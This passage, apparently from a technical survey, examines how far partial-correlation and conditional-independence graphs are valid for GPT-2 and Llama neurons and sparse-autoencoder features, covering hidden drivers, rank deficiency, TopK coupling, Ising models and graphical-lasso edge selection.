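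Θ_jk = −W_jk / σ_k² + Σ_ℓ W_jℓ W_kℓ / σ_ℓ²,

where the sum runs over the units ℓ that come after k. The first term is the direct connection. The sum contributes one term for each later unit that both j and k feed. So Θ_jk can differ from zero only if one unit feeds the other or the two share an effect. Statisticians call the graph with both kinds of edge the moral graph, because it "marries" the parents of each unit. The result holds for linear systems even if the noise is not Gaussian.

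The two parts of the formula can cancel. Suppose A feeds B with weight 1, both feed E with weight 1, and all the noise variances are 1. Then Θ_AB = −1 + 1 = 0, so the graph has no edge between A and B even though they are directly connected. Loh and Bühlmann assume that this does not happen. Exact cancellation would have probability zero if the weights were independent draws from a continuous distribution, but trained weights are not. Partial cancellation can also weaken a real edge until it falls below a study's cut-off.

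Conditioning can also reveal a relation that plain correlation hides or reverses. In the earlier example where a later unit B receives C with weight 1.25 and A with weight −1, the correlation of A and B was zero. If B's noise also has variance 0.04, their partial correlation given C is −0.71. In the corpus that was half code and half prose, two units had a correlation of 0.25 overall but −0.5 within each half. Adding a unit that is 1 on code and 0 on prose, and conditioning on it, would give a partial correlation of −0.5.

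### Units left out of the graph

Conditioning accounts only for the units a researcher recorded. In the common-driver example, leaving D out of the graph brings back the correlation of 0.5. Yatsenko and colleagues warn that unrecorded parts of a circuit can create conditional dependence between neurons that do not interact. They write that a researcher would have to record every neuron the pair interacts with to read a conditional edge as a direct interaction.

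Recording more of the units that share the driver helps, because together they reveal its value. Suppose p units each equal an unrecorded driver D plus independent noise, all with variance 1. Take two of them, A and B, and condition on the other p − 2. Each of those units is a noisy measurement of D, and together they reduce the variance of D from 1 to 1/(p − 1). What remains uncertain about D is all that A and B still have in common, so their conditional covariance is 1/(p − 1). Each also has its own noise, so each has conditional variance 1 + 1/(p − 1) = p/(p − 1). The partial correlation is therefore

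[1/(p − 1)] / [p/(p − 1)] = 1/p.

With two units, the partial correlation is 0.5, the same as the plain correlation. With ten it is 0.1, and with the 768 coordinates of a GPT-2 layer it is 0.0013. It never reaches zero, so the true graph has an edge between every pair of units, although with many units every edge is very weak. If D were in the graph, there would be only p edges, one from D to each unit. The dense graph follows from the true covariance matrix, so collecting more tokens would only estimate that graph more accurately.

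A driver that feeds just a few of the recorded units is a bigger problem. If it feeds only three, each pair of them keeps a partial correlation of 1/3 however many units the graph has, which is strong enough to be mistaken for an interaction.

A language model has many possible drivers of this kind. A graph of one layer's neurons omits the attention heads, the neurons of other layers and everything that attention brings in from other tokens. A graph of SAE features omits the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges both this error and the residual stream as sources of unrecorded influence. It argues that its sparsity penalty removes weak dependencies, including those caused by missing units, and leaves a conservative map of the strongest ones. The 1/p result supports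 this argument only for drivers that feed a large share of the recorded units. Drivers that feed just a few units can create false edges as strong as real ones.

### Separating hidden influences from direct edges

Statisticians have tried to model the hidden units instead of ignoring them. Chandrasekaran, Parrilo and Willsky (2010), in *Latent variable graphical model selection via convex optimization*, start from a Gaussian system of p recorded and h hidden units. They show that the precision matrix of the recorded units alone has the form

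Θ = S − L.

S is the precision matrix of the recorded units when the hidden ones are held fixed. If few recorded units interact directly, S is sparse, meaning that most of its entries are zero. L represents the effect of the hidden units on the recorded ones. Its rank, the number of independent patterns needed to build it, is at most h. In the example with one driver, every entry of L is 1/(p + 1) and S is the identity matrix, which has no edges, so all the edges in the dense graph come from L.

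Their method estimates the two matrices together by minimising

−(log-likelihood of S − L) + λ(γ‖S‖₁ + tr L),

subject to S − L being a valid precision matrix and L having no negative eigenvalues. Here ‖S‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of S, and penalising it favours sparse solutions. The trace tr L is the sum of the diagonal entries of L, and penalising it favours low rank. The settings λ and γ control the overall penalty and the balance between its two parts. The problem is convex, so an optimiser cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best.

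Splitting Θ in this way can still be ambiguous, because many pairs of matrices have the same difference. Wainwright (2012), in *Discussion*, calls this a major challenge that does not arise without hidden variables. Chandrasekaran and colleagues resolve it with two conditions. Each recorded unit must interact directly with only a few others, since a densely connected cluster could be mistaken for the effect of a hidden unit. Each hidden unit's influence must also be spread over many recorded units, since a hidden unit that influences only three could be mistaken for direct interactions among those three.

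Language models probably meet the second condition for some influences but not others. Token position or the language of a text may affect most units in a layer, and L could capture their effects. A narrow concept that affects a few neurons would leave edges in S. The correction also requires more data. When each unit has a bounded number of neighbours, the proof needs a number of samples proportional to p, compared with log p for the standard method without hidden units. Even a correct L would not identify the hidden units, because infinitely many arrangements of them produce the same L.

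Yatsenko and colleagues tried the decomposition on the visual cortex of sedated mice. They used calcium imaging to record nearly every neuron in small blocks of tissue, 150 to 350 cells at a time, at 27 sites in 14 animals. They then compared how well five estimates of the covariance matrix predicted held-out data. One was the raw sample covariance, and another shrank the covariances towards zero. The other three used hidden factors alone, sparse partial correlations alone, or both.

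The combined model did best. Its median advantage per cell and time bin was 0.0059 nats (a unit of log-likelihood) over the sparse model, 0.0029 over the hidden-factor model and 0.0016 over simple shrinkage. The differences were small but consistent across sites. Sparse partial correlations alone did worst of the three simpler regularised models, which suggests that unrecorded activity had an important influence even in recordings this complete.

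At one site with 292 cells, the model that Yatsenko and colleagues fitted had 72 hidden units. Its sparse part had no edge between 92.8% of the pairs of recorded cells, which left each cell with about 21 neighbours. When they picked as many pairs as there were edges, choosing those with the strongest plain correlations, only 27.7% of the pairs were also edges in the sparse part. More than a quarter of the sparse edges were negative, although the plain correlations were mostly positive.

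The choice between correlation and partial correlation therefore changes most of the graph. Yatsenko and colleagues had no wiring diagram for these cells, and they write that it is not yet clear which method corresponds best to anatomy. Cortical neurons connect mostly to nearby cells, and the results fit that pattern. Positive edges were 3.2 times as common between cells less than 25 micrometres apart as between cells more than 150 micrometres apart, and partial correlations fell faster with distance than plain correlations did.

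### Which units to condition on

Unlike neuroscientists, who are often limited to the cells their microscope can image, interpretability researchers can record any part of the model. They can therefore choose the conditioning set, and that choice determines which question they are answering.

MLP neurons in the same layer do not receive each other's outputs, so if a study records only those neurons, no conditional edge among them can be a direct interaction. An edge means that the pair shares some input that the other neurons in the layer do not fully account for. Adding that input to the graph would remove the edge, but adding the layer's entire input would leave no variation to correlate, because that input determines every neuron's activation.

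Conditioning on earlier layers is the natural way to find what feeds a unit. Loh and Bühlmann note that if the order of the units is known, one can regress each unit on those that come before it. They considered a known order unrealistic except in special cases, but a transformer is such a case, since its layers run in a fixed sequence. In a fully recorded linear system with independent noise, this regression recovers the weights. It correctly gives zero for the independent pair that shares a common effect, and it finds the connection from A to B that cancelled in Θ.

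Yin and colleagues use this approach in CircuitLasso, which regresses each unit on units earlier in the computation, with a penalty that sets weak coefficients to zero. They tested it on small transformers whose true circuits are known and on one task that is more realistic. CircuitLasso wrongly added or missed an average of 3.16 edges per circuit, compared with 2.98 for a leading method based on interventions. About four fifths of CircuitLasso's errors were missed edges.

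Yin and colleagues' larger example shows that false edges can appear even when the layer order is right. They applied the method to SAE features of GPT-2 Small on 8,551 sentences from a grammar dataset. The method linked a layer 12 feature for words ending in "-self" to a layer 11 feature for hunger and thirst. They call this link spurious and suggest it arose because the two concepts often appear in the same sentences. They also averaged each feature over all the tokens of a sentence, which makes such links more likely because features that fire on different words can then rise and fall together.

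Unrecorded drivers have much the same effect here as in the undirected graph. Suppose a hidden unit feeds one later feature and k recorded earlier features, each with independent noise, and the hidden unit and all the noise terms have variance 1. The regression gives each earlier feature a coefficient of 1/(k + 1), or 0.5 when k = 1, even though none of them feeds the later one.

Including later layers is the riskiest choice, because a later unit is a common effect of the units that feed it. The error from conditioning on it does not shrink as the graph grows. Let p independent neurons with variance 1 all feed one later unit, which equals their sum plus noise of variance 1. Once the later unit and the other p − 2 neurons are known, the sum of the remaining two is known up to the noise. This is the common-effect example again, so every pair has a partial correlation of −0.5, whether p is 2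 or 768. By contrast, leaving out a driver of all p units produces edges of strength only 1/p. Transformers contain many common effects, since each coordinate of the residual stream is a sum of contributions from many heads and neurons.

A researcher can also condition on a later unit by selecting data, even if that unit isn't in the graph. Computing correlations only on tokens where a late feature is active, or only on prompts that the model refuses, restricts the value of something the earlier units affect. This can create correlations between earlier units that are independent in the full data.

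Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri (2026), in *Patch-Effect Graph Kernels for LLM Interpretability*, built a partial-correlation graph from the patch effects of 120 positions in the residual stream, covering all 12 layers of GPT-2 Small. To measure a node's patch effect, they run the model on a corrupted prompt, replace the node's activation with its value from the original prompt, and record how much the output changes. They describe the partial correlation as removing shared upstream causes, but inverting the full covariance matrix also conditions on all downstream nodes. Because patch effects are not activations, the common-effect formula does not apply to them directly, and it is unclear how much the later nodes distort the graph.

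They checked their edges by patching both nodes of a pair on new prompts. The first node's average influence on the second node's activation was 0.305 for the top 50 edges by partial correlation, 0.373 for the top 50 by plain correlation, and 0.122 for random pairs. They also measured how much more the output changed when they patched both nodes than when they patched only the second. This difference averaged 0.053 for partial correlation, 0.018 for plain correlation, and 0.073 for random pairs, with wide variation. Selecting edges by either type of correlation therefore found influential nodes more often than chance, but conditioning did not improve the selection. There was no sign that the selected pairs carried more of the effect on the output than random pairs did.

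### What a conditional edge leaves open

The precision matrix is symmetric, and as Masuda and colleagues note, symmetric matrices of this kind do not in principle reveal the direction of an edge. The chain A → B → C, the reversed chain C → B → A and the common driver A ← B → C can all produce the correlations 0.6, 0.6 and 0.36, and therefore the same Θ. Loh and Bühlmann prove that direction can be recovered in a linear system if the noise variances are known up to a common factor, but there is little reason to expect this condition to hold for activations. As Yin and colleagues point out, activations are deterministic functions of the prompt, so the "noise" in a regression is mostly the error of the linear approximation. In a transformer, the order of the layers can determine an edge's direction, but not whether the edge is real.

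The strength of an edge also depends on noise, so it doesn't measure the size of an effect. Suppose A has variance 1 and feeds B with weight 1, with no other units. The correlation between A and B is 0.71 if B's noise has variance 1 and 0.32 if it has variance 9, but raising A by one raises B by one in both cases. Yin and colleagues therefore use their coefficients to rank dependencies and warn against reading them as exact causal effects.

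A missing edge does not rule out a causal effect either. In the chain, A and C have a partial correlation of zero, but raising A raises B, which raises C. A researcher who ablated A would see C change, even though the graph correctly has no edge between A and C.

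## Is a conditional-independence graph well defined for a neural network?

The rule that a zero in the precision matrix means a missing edge assumes that the data are Gaussian, that the covariance matrix is invertible, and that each unit still varies when all the others are fixed. Activations usually break at least one of these assumptions, because the network computes some units from others and often computes many units from a vector with far fewer dimensions. Depending on which units are included, the literal definition can give a graph with no edges or one with an edge between every pair.

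### Units computed from other units

If a graph includes an MLP layer's whole input, the activations of that layer's neurons are constants once we condition on that input. A constant is independent of everything, so the graph has no edges between those neurons, whatever they compute.

Determinism can remove the other edges too. Suppose x and y are independent units in one layer, and two later units are S = x + y and T = x − y. Any two of these four values determine the other two. Each pair is therefore constant given the remaining two units, which makes the pair conditionally independent, so the graph on all four units has no edges. Regressing S on the earlier units alone would still recover both inputs, because x and y still vary.

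Exact copies hide each other's edges. Suppose A and A′ have the same activation on every token, with variance 1, and a third unit depends on both:

B = ½A + ½A′ + e,

where e is independent noise with variance 1. B has a correlation of 0.71 with each copy. But anyone who knows A′ already knows A, so A and B are independent given A′, and A′ and B are independent given A. The only edge in the graph joins the two copies, and B looks unrelated to both. Deleting one copy from the recording would bring back an edge of strength 0.71 between B and the other.

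Near-copies have almost the same effect. If A and A′ share a signal with variance 1 and each has its own noise with variance 0.01, the partial correlation is 0.07 between B and either copy, and 0.98 between the two copies. A cut-off of 0.1 would remove both edges to B.

*Structure estimation for discrete graphical models* (Loh and Wainwright, 2012) covers only strictly positive distributions, in which every combination of values has nonzero probability. The Hammersley–Clifford theorem, which connects the edges of a graph to the form of the joint distribution, relies on this condition. A unit that is an exact function of other recorded units violates it because some combinations of values never occur. For example, two units that are exact copies never take different values.

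### More units than dimensions

Each MLP layer of GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons, which all read the same 768-dimensional vector x. Before the nonlinearity σ, their values (the pre-activations) are z = Wx + b. If Σ is the covariance matrix of x, then

cov(z) = W Σ Wᵀ.

This matrix has 3,072 rows, but its rank is at most 768. At least 2,304 independent linear relations among the pre-activations hold exactly on every token, so their covariance matrix has no inverse and the precision matrix does not exist.

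Collecting more tokens does not raise the rank above 768, because that limit comes from the width of the model. In *The Nonparanormal* (2009), Liu, Lafferty and Wasserman discuss a different shortage of rank, which arises when a sample has fewer observations than variables and disappears as the sample grows. According to *Efficient Differentiable Causal Discovery via Reliable Super-Structure Learning* (2026), the graphical lasso relies on a positive-definite, and therefore invertible, covariance matrix to be well posed. Its penalty allows it to return a matrix even without one, but here there is no true precision matrix for the result to approximate.

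The conditional-independence graph exists in this case, but it is empty. For any two neurons, the other 3,070 pre-activations determine x if their weight vectors span all 768 dimensions. Given those pre-activations, both neurons are constant and therefore conditionally independent.

Normalisation lowers the maximum rank from 768 to 767, because GPT-2 subtracts the mean of the 768 coordinates from each of them before the vector enters the MLP layer, which removes one dimension. GPT-2 also divides by their standard deviation, which fixes the vector's length, but this constraint is not linear and so does not reduce the rank further.

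The nonlinearity has a larger effect. Let x be a standard normal variable, and let two neurons have pre-activations x and −x. Their correlation is −1, so their covariance matrix has no inverse. After a ReLU, the activations max(x, 0) and max(−x, 0) have a correlation of −0.47, so their covariance matrix has an inverse. Similarly, 3,072 activations can have an invertible covariance matrix even though their pre-activations do not.

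The extra rank comes from the nonlinearity of σ, but the neurons still depend on the same 768 numbers. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU whose output is almost never exactly zero, so the other 3,070 activations almost certainly still determine x. The precision matrix then exists and may have many non-zero entries, while the conditional-independence graph has no edges. A study that inverts the covariance of these activations estimates linear partial correlations, which in this case give no information about conditional independence.

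SAEs have even more units per dimension. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (2026) uses an SAE with 24,576 features on the 768-dimensional residual stream of GPT-2 Small, so the pre-activations have rank at most 768, about 3% of the number of features. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) note in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* that feature directions must be linearly dependent when they outnumber the dimensions. But an SAE sets most features to zero on each token. If 32 features are active, their values give 32 equations for 768 unknowns, which leaves most of the input undetermined. The argument for an empty graph therefore does not apply to SAE features.

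The rank limit also does not apply to every graph of a transformer. For example, the architecture does not force exact linear relations among the attention-head activations that Li and colleagues recorded.

### Skewed, heavy-tailed and mostly zero activations

Even when the precision matrix exists, its zeros may not match the missing edges of the conditional-independence graph unless the data are Gaussian, and activations are far from Gaussian. Neuron activations are typically skewed, massive activations give some hidden-state coordinates very heavy tails, and SAE features are mostly zero.

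Two neurons that respond to the same input through a ReLU show how large the error can be. Let D be a recorded driver with a standard normal distribution, and let

A = max(D, 0) + e_A and B = max(D, 0) + e_B,

where the noise terms are independent and have variance 0.04. Given D, the two neurons are independent, so the graph should have no edge between them. Their plain correlation is 0.89. The partial correlation removes only the best straight-line prediction from D, and the curved part that remains has variance 0.09 in both neurons. The partial correlation is therefore 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.04) = 0.69. Conditioning on the true common cause has barely weakened the false edge.

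The opposite error is also possible. If A is symmetric around zero and B = A², their correlation is zero although A determines B.

Loh and Wainwright worked out when the inverse covariance of binary (on/off) units recovers the conditional-independence graph. In their example of four units in a chain, 1–2–3–4, where neighbours tend to be on together, the zeros of the inverse covariance matched the missing edges exactly. When they joined unit 4 to unit 1 to make a ring, the inverse had no zeros, even though units on opposite sides of the ring are independent given the other two. With their settings, the partial correlation is 0.003 for opposite units and 0.10 for neighbours. A threshold would remove such a weak false edge, but a significance test on enough data would detect it.

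Loh and Wainwright prove that the match holds for trees, and for graphs made of fully connected clusters that overlap in at most one unit. It generally fails for other graphs, and methods built for Gaussian data, such as the graphical lasso, then converge to the wrong graph however large the sample. There is little reason to expect the features of a language model to form a tree.

They also propose fixing this by adding products of units as extra variables. In the ring, adding the product of units 1 and 3 restores the zero between units 2 and 4. If no unit has more than d neighbours, a researcher can recover each unit's neighbours by regressing that unit on every product of up to d other units. With 512 features and d = 3, each regression has about 22 million predictors.

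Rank-based methods handle some kinds of non-Gaussian data with less computation. Liu and colleagues assume that the units become jointly Gaussian once each is transformed by its own increasing function, a model they call the nonparanormal. Missing edges are then zeros in the inverse covariance of the transformed units. To estimate each function, they rank a unit's values across the sample, trim the extreme ranks, and replace each rank with the matching quantile of a normal distribution. Liu, Han and colleagues (2012), in *The Nonparanormal SKEPTIC*, avoid this step by working directly from rank correlations. The correlation between two transformed units is 2 sin(πρ_S / 6), where ρ_S is their Spearman correlation. They prove that the method converges at the fastest rate possible for Gaussian data, and suggest that the nonparanormal can be a "safe replacement" for the Gaussian model.

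Ranks are robust to massive activations but much less useful for sparse features. An increasing function gives equal values to equal inputs, so if a feature is zero on 99% of tokens, 99% of its transformed values are still identical, which is impossible for a Gaussian variable. The nonparanormal also restricts how units depend on each other. In the ReLU example, A does not change with D when D is negative, and no separate rescaling of A and D can make that relation Gaussian. The model also requires an invertible covariance matrix after the transformation, so it can't fix true matrix rank deficiency.

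### Features that compete for a fixed number of places

A TopK SAE keeps the k largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) notes that this couples the activations, since whether one feature is active depends on the values of the others. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) found that, for a given number of features, TopK SAEs give a better trade-off between accurate reconstruction and sparsity than ReLU SAEs.

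The size of this effect is easy to calculate when the features are interchangeable. Let s_i be 1 if feature i is active and 0 otherwise. Suppose there are m features, each with variance v, and every pair has covariance c. Exactly k features are active on each token, so the sum of the s_i never varies:

m v + m(m − 1) c = 0.

Every pair therefore has correlation c / v = −1/(m − 1). With 512 features, the correlation is −0.002, too weak to matter in most correlation graphs.

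Conditioning on the other features makes this dependence much stronger. If we know which features other than A and B are active, we can subtract their number from k to find how many of A and B are active. If the answer is one, the state of A reveals the state of B. Every pair is therefore conditionally dependent, and the graph has an edge between every two of the m features even if the TopK rule is the only thing that links them. The partial correlation of every pair is exactly −1, because the errors from predicting A and B with the other features always add up to zero.

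Leaving features out of the graph weakens the effect quickly. If a study records only q of the m interchangeable features, the partial correlation is

−1/(m − q + 1).

Dropping ten of the 512 features weakens the partial correlation from −1 to −0.09, and dropping half weakens it to −0.004. Dropping features that never fire makes no difference, because the others still fill all k places. Recording the size of each activation instead of whether the feature is on removes the exact −1, but the number of active features still determines how many places are left.

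Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, relax the rule. During training, they keep the largest activations across a batch of tokens, so that k features are active per token on average. One of their SAEs activated a single feature on some tokens and more than 80 on others. *Priors in Time* (2025) formulates TopK as a separate constraint on each token and BatchTopK as one constraint shared by all the tokens in a batch.

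After training, Bussmann and colleagues replace the batch rule with a single fixed threshold for all features. The activations on one input then do not depend on the rest of the batch, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains. They also no longer depend on how the other features rank, so both the correlation of −1/(m − 1) and the fully connected graph disappear. Researchers still use both types of SAE. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), for example, uses TopK SAEs for Qwen and Llama models and, for Gemma, SAEs that have a learned threshold for each feature.

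### An Ising model of SAE features

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, tried to build a conditional-independence graph suited to sparse features in order to find groups of features that jointly represent one concept. Language models often represent a concept with many possible values along a curved, low-dimensional shape, called a manifold. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the days of the week form a circle. An SAE tends to split such a shape among many features. On the manifold for calendar years, most of their SAEs had some features that fired for years ending in a particular digit and others that carried information about the decade.

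Because SAE activations are sparse and never negative, Bhalla and colleagues rejected Gaussian methods. They reduced each activation to s_a = 1 if feature a is active and −1 if it is not, and fitted an Ising model, which physicists first used to describe magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ_{a<b} J_ab s_a s_b + Σ_a h_a s_a).

The field h_a accounts for how often feature a fires. The coupling J_ab plays the same role as an entry of the precision matrix for Gaussian data, so features a and b have no edge between them when J_ab = 0.

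Computing p(s) exactly would require a sum over every possible on-off pattern, of which 512 features have 2⁵¹². Pseudo-likelihood avoids this sum by predicting each feature from all the others. In the Ising model, the probability that feature a is active given the rest is

1 / (1 + exp(−2(h_a + Σ_b J_ab s_b))),

which is a logistic regression. The method chooses the couplings that make these predictions as accurate as possible over all features. Fitting each regression separately could produce equations that contradict each other. *Covariate-dependent Graphical Model Estimation via Neural Networks with Statistical Guarantees* (2025) points out that conditional models of this kind do not define a joint distribution unless they meet further conditions. Bhalla and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring J_ab = J_ba throughout. They also penalise couplings, and choose the strength of the penalty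 with the extended Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that rewards fit and charges for each edge.

They first tested the method on artificial data with known structure. They made six versions of each of eight types of shape, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips. Each data point was a 128-dimensional vector, the sum of points from four of these 48 manifolds and a very small amount of noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 features at values of k from 3 to 25, fitted the Ising model, and grouped the features with a community-detection algorithm. At k of about 8 to 16, the couplings formed clean blocks that matched the true manifolds. The blocks were weak at lower k and fragmented at higher k.

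This benchmark doesn't test whether the method can separate features of the same manifold from features of different concepts that tend to appear in the same text, which is what Bhalla and colleagues want it to do. They chose the four manifolds for each data point uniformly at random from 48, so no two concepts tended to appear together. The only dependence between manifolds was a slight negative correlation of −1/47, which comes from always choosing exactly four. In real text, two concepts that often occur together can remain dependent given everything else in the graph, and their features would then have a non-zero coupling.

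They next compared five ways of measuring how closely two SAE features of Llama-3.1-8B are related:

- the angle between the features' directions (cosine similarity)
- the conditional share (how often one feature is active when the other is)
- the Pearson correlation of their activations
- pointwise mutual information
- the Ising coupling.

The test used three manifolds (colours, days and temperature) and the top three features for each, selected using labelled data. A good measure would give high values to the nine pairs within a manifold and low values to the 27 pairs across manifolds. The Ising couplings and the conditional share separated the groups most cleanly, while cosine similarity and Pearson correlation did not recover them.

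Bhalla and colleagues call the conditional share "conditional co-activation", but it conditions only on one member of the pair and ignores every other feature, so it is a co-activation measure. It worked as well as the Ising model, so the result gives no evidence that holding the other features fixed improved the grouping. The comparison used only nine features, which is too few to show that the two methods are equally good in general.

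The last experiment searched for groups without using labels, in a BatchTopK SAE with 32,768 features and k = 64. The method found groups for temperature, colours and political bias, which the researchers already knew about, and a new one for uncertainty and measurement error in scientific text. This is a better demonstration that the couplings are useful for generating hypotheses, but it does not establish that each coupling is a true conditional dependence.

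### The condition that every pattern is possible

Bhalla and colleagues cite a theorem to justify reading J as a conditional-independence graph. The theorem requires p(s) > 0 for every on-off pattern s, but a strict TopK rule gives probability zero to any pattern with more or fewer than k active features. The theorem therefore does not apply to a graph of all the features in the artificial benchmark.

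The violation also makes the signs of the couplings ambiguous. When exactly k features are active, the sum of s_a s_b over all pairs is the same on every token. Adding a constant to every coupling then leaves the relative probabilities of the possible patterns unchanged, so mostly positive and mostly negative couplings can fit the data equally well. Pseudo-likelihood favours negative values because a feature is less likely to be active when k others already are, and the penalty limits how negative the couplings become.

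The ambiguity matters because Bhalla and colleagues interpret the signs. They take positive couplings within a group as evidence that its features fire together across the whole manifold, and negative couplings as evidence that each feature fires when the others don't. The constraint makes this interpretation less secure, although the clean blocks in the benchmark suggest that it did not hide which features belong together.

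BatchTopK drops the requirement that exactly k features be active at once, but some patterns are still impossible. If two features read the same direction in the residual stream but have different thresholds, the one with the higher threshold can never be active without the other. With 32,768 features, impossible patterns are unavoidable. Each feature's threshold cuts the 4,096-dimensional space of Llama's activations in two, and 32,768 such cuts create fewer than 2^17,812 regions. Each region has one on-off pattern, so almost all of the 2^32,768 conceivable patterns cannot occur. It is unclear how much this distorts the couplings, since most of those patterns would be extremely rare anyway.

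The theorem also assumes that features interact only in pairs. Suppose A and B are each active half the time, independently, and C is active when exactly one of them is. No two of the three are correlated, so an Ising model fitted to them would have no couplings, even though any two determine the third.

Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of analysis "a workaround, not a solution". They write that features responding to several things muddle the co-activation signal, and that how the SAE divides the manifold limits how good the groups can be. They found that SAEs trained on Llama usually spread a manifold over many overlapping features, which is when communities in J are least clear.

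The set of features also depends on the SAE. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the features of TopK SAEs are sensitive to the random seed used for initialization. A conditional edge depends on every other unit in the graph, so a new seed can change both the nodes and the edges between nodes that reappear. Bhalla and colleagues compared different SAEs and found only weak agreement between individual features, but strong agreement in the shape of each manifold. A graph with groups of features as nodes might therefore be more reproducible than one with single features.

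### The limits of conditional-independence tests

A researcher who avoids Gaussian and Ising models still has to make some assumptions about the data if the units being held fixed have a continuous distribution. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves that no useful test exists in this case without them. If a test reports a false dependence with probability at most α for every distribution in which A and B are independent given R, then it detects a true dependence with probability at most α, whatever the sample size, which is no better than reporting an edge at random with probability α.

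A researcher can test whether A and B are independent by shuffling the values of B across tokens and seeing how often the shuffled data give an equally strong relation. The same test for independence given R would have to shuffle B only among tokens with the same value of R, and when R is continuous, no two tokens share a value. A finite sample also can't rule out that distant decimal places of R encode the value of A, which would make A constant given R and therefore independent of B given R. This would be contrived in most fields, but in a neural network many units are exact functions of others.

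The theorem does not apply if R takes only a few values, because a researcher can then run an ordinary test within each value and combine the results. Binarised SAE features make R discrete, but with 510 other features, nearly every token is likely to have its own pattern, so there would be almost nothing to shuffle within each pattern.

Shah and Peters conclude that a test needs assumptions that researchers can judge for the problem at hand. They propose the generalised covariance measure, which replaces the two linear regressions behind a partial correlation with regressions of any kind. It then multiplies the two prediction errors for each observation and tests whether the average product is zero. The test is valid if the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors, measured against the true averages of A and B given R, shrinks faster than 1/n. It can miss dependence that leaves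 the average product at zero.

This would correct the ReLU example. A flexible regression could learn that both neurons follow max(D, 0), leaving only the independent noise terms, whereas the linear regression left a partial correlation of 0.69. A real network, though, may have no such noise. If one neuron is regressed on thousands of others, a linear regression leaves the nonlinear part of the relationship in the residual, a more flexible regression leaves less, and one that learned the network's computation exactly would leave no residual at all. The edges would then depend on how closely the regression fits. To make the graph well defined, a study has to specify the regression method as part of its estimand, along with the units and the corpus.

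## How do sparse precision estimators choose edges, and when do they choose wrongly?

Inverting a sample covariance matrix rarely gives a usable graph. The matrix has no inverse when there are more units than tokens. Even when the inverse exists, sampling error keeps its entries from being exactly zero, so every pair of units has an edge. Sparse estimators get exact zeros by penalising nonzero entries. This makes the graph readable, but some of the zeros, and even some of the edges, come from the penalty.

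### The graphical lasso

Given the sample covariance matrix S, the graphical lasso chooses the positive-definite matrix Θ that minimises

tr(SΘ) − log det Θ + λ Σ_{i≠j} |Θ_ij|.

The first two terms measure how poorly Θ fits the data. For Gaussian data they are the negative log-likelihood, apart from constants and a scale factor. The trace tr(SΘ) alone would be smallest for a matrix of zeros, but −log det Θ grows without limit as Θ approaches a matrix with no inverse. Their sum is smallest at Θ = S⁻¹, if that inverse exists. The last term is the penalty λ times the sum of the absolute values of the off-diagonal entries. An off-diagonal entry is set to exactly zero if moving it away from zero would improve the fit by less than it would increase this last term. *High-dimensional covariance estimation by minimizing ℓ1-penalized log-determinant divergence* (Ravikumar, Wainwright and colleagues,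 2011) shows that the problem has exactly one solution for any λ above zero, provided every unit varies in the sample.

Let W = Θ⁻¹ be the fitted covariance matrix. At the solution, W_ij differs from S_ij by exactly λ for every pair with an edge, and by at most λ for every pair without one. The graphical lasso therefore leaves out an edge when the rest of the graph can reproduce the pair's covariance to within λ.

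This rule can create a false edge even without sampling error. In the earlier chain A → B → C, neighbours have a correlation of 0.6, and A and C have a correlation of 0.36. With λ = 0.1, the fitted correlations between neighbours shrink to 0.5. The chain then implies a correlation of 0.25 between A and C, which is 0.11 below the actual value. This gap is larger than λ, so the graphical lasso joins A to C. The false edge is weak, with a partial correlation of 0.013, and a λ of 0.2 or more would remove it. More tokens would not remove it, because the correlations here are already exact.

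### Neighbourhood selection

Meinshausen and Bühlmann proposed a different method in 2006, which fits one unit at a time:

1. Regress unit i on all the other units, choosing the coefficients β that minimise (1/2n) Σ_t (x_it − Σ_j β_j x_jt)² + λ Σ_j |β_j|, where t runs over the n tokens.
2. Record the units with non-zero coefficients as the neighbours of i.
3. Repeat for each of the p units.
4. Merge the results into one graph.

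The last step needs a rule because the regression for unit A may select unit B even if the regression for B does not select A. The AND rule draws an edge only if each unit selects the other. The OR rule draws an edge if either unit selects the other, so it always gives at least as many edges as the AND rule.

The choice between the AND and OR rules matters most for hubs. Suppose a hub drives 100 units and has a correlation of 0.5 with each. Without a penalty, the regression predicting one of those units gives the hub a coefficient of 0.5, while the regression predicting the hub gives each of the 100 units a coefficient of 0.02. The AND rule is likely to lose many of these edges.

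In the chain, neighbourhood selection avoids the false edge between A and C. With λ = 0.1, the regression for A gives B a coefficient of 0.5. The remaining covariance between A and C is 0.36 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.06, which is less than λ, so C's coefficient is zero. The disadvantage is that the method finds the pattern of zeros without estimating the full precision matrix (Kovács, Ruckstuhl and colleagues, 2021, *Graphical Elastic Net and Target Matrices*).

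The graphical lasso has many alternatives, including CLIME and ridge estimators. CLIME looks for the matrix Θ with the smallest entries that makes SΘ nearly the identity. In simulations with 100 variables, *Beyond Local Independence* (2026) found CLIME about as accurate as the graphical lasso but slower, taking 30 seconds instead of 4 in one setting. Ridge estimators penalise squared entries and have a closed-form solution, but they don't produce exact zeros, so a researcher has to choose edges with a separate threshold.

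### Irrepresentability and the diamond graph

Both lasso methods reliably find the right graph only under a condition called irrepresentability, or incoherence. Roughly, the units inside a neighbourhood must not predict the units outside it too well.

For neighbourhood selection, let N be the true neighbours of unit i, and let j be any other unit. With all units standardised, the condition is

‖Σ_jN (Σ_NN)⁻¹‖₁ ≤ 1 − α for some α > 0.

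The vector inside the norm contains the coefficients from regressing j on N, and ‖·‖₁ adds up their absolute values. The limit is 1 because the penalty leaves a covariance of size λ unexplained between unit i and each true neighbour. The unexplained covariance between i and j is the sum of these, weighted by j's coefficients on the neighbours. If the norm exceeds 1, this sum can exceed λ in size, and the method then adds j as a false neighbour.

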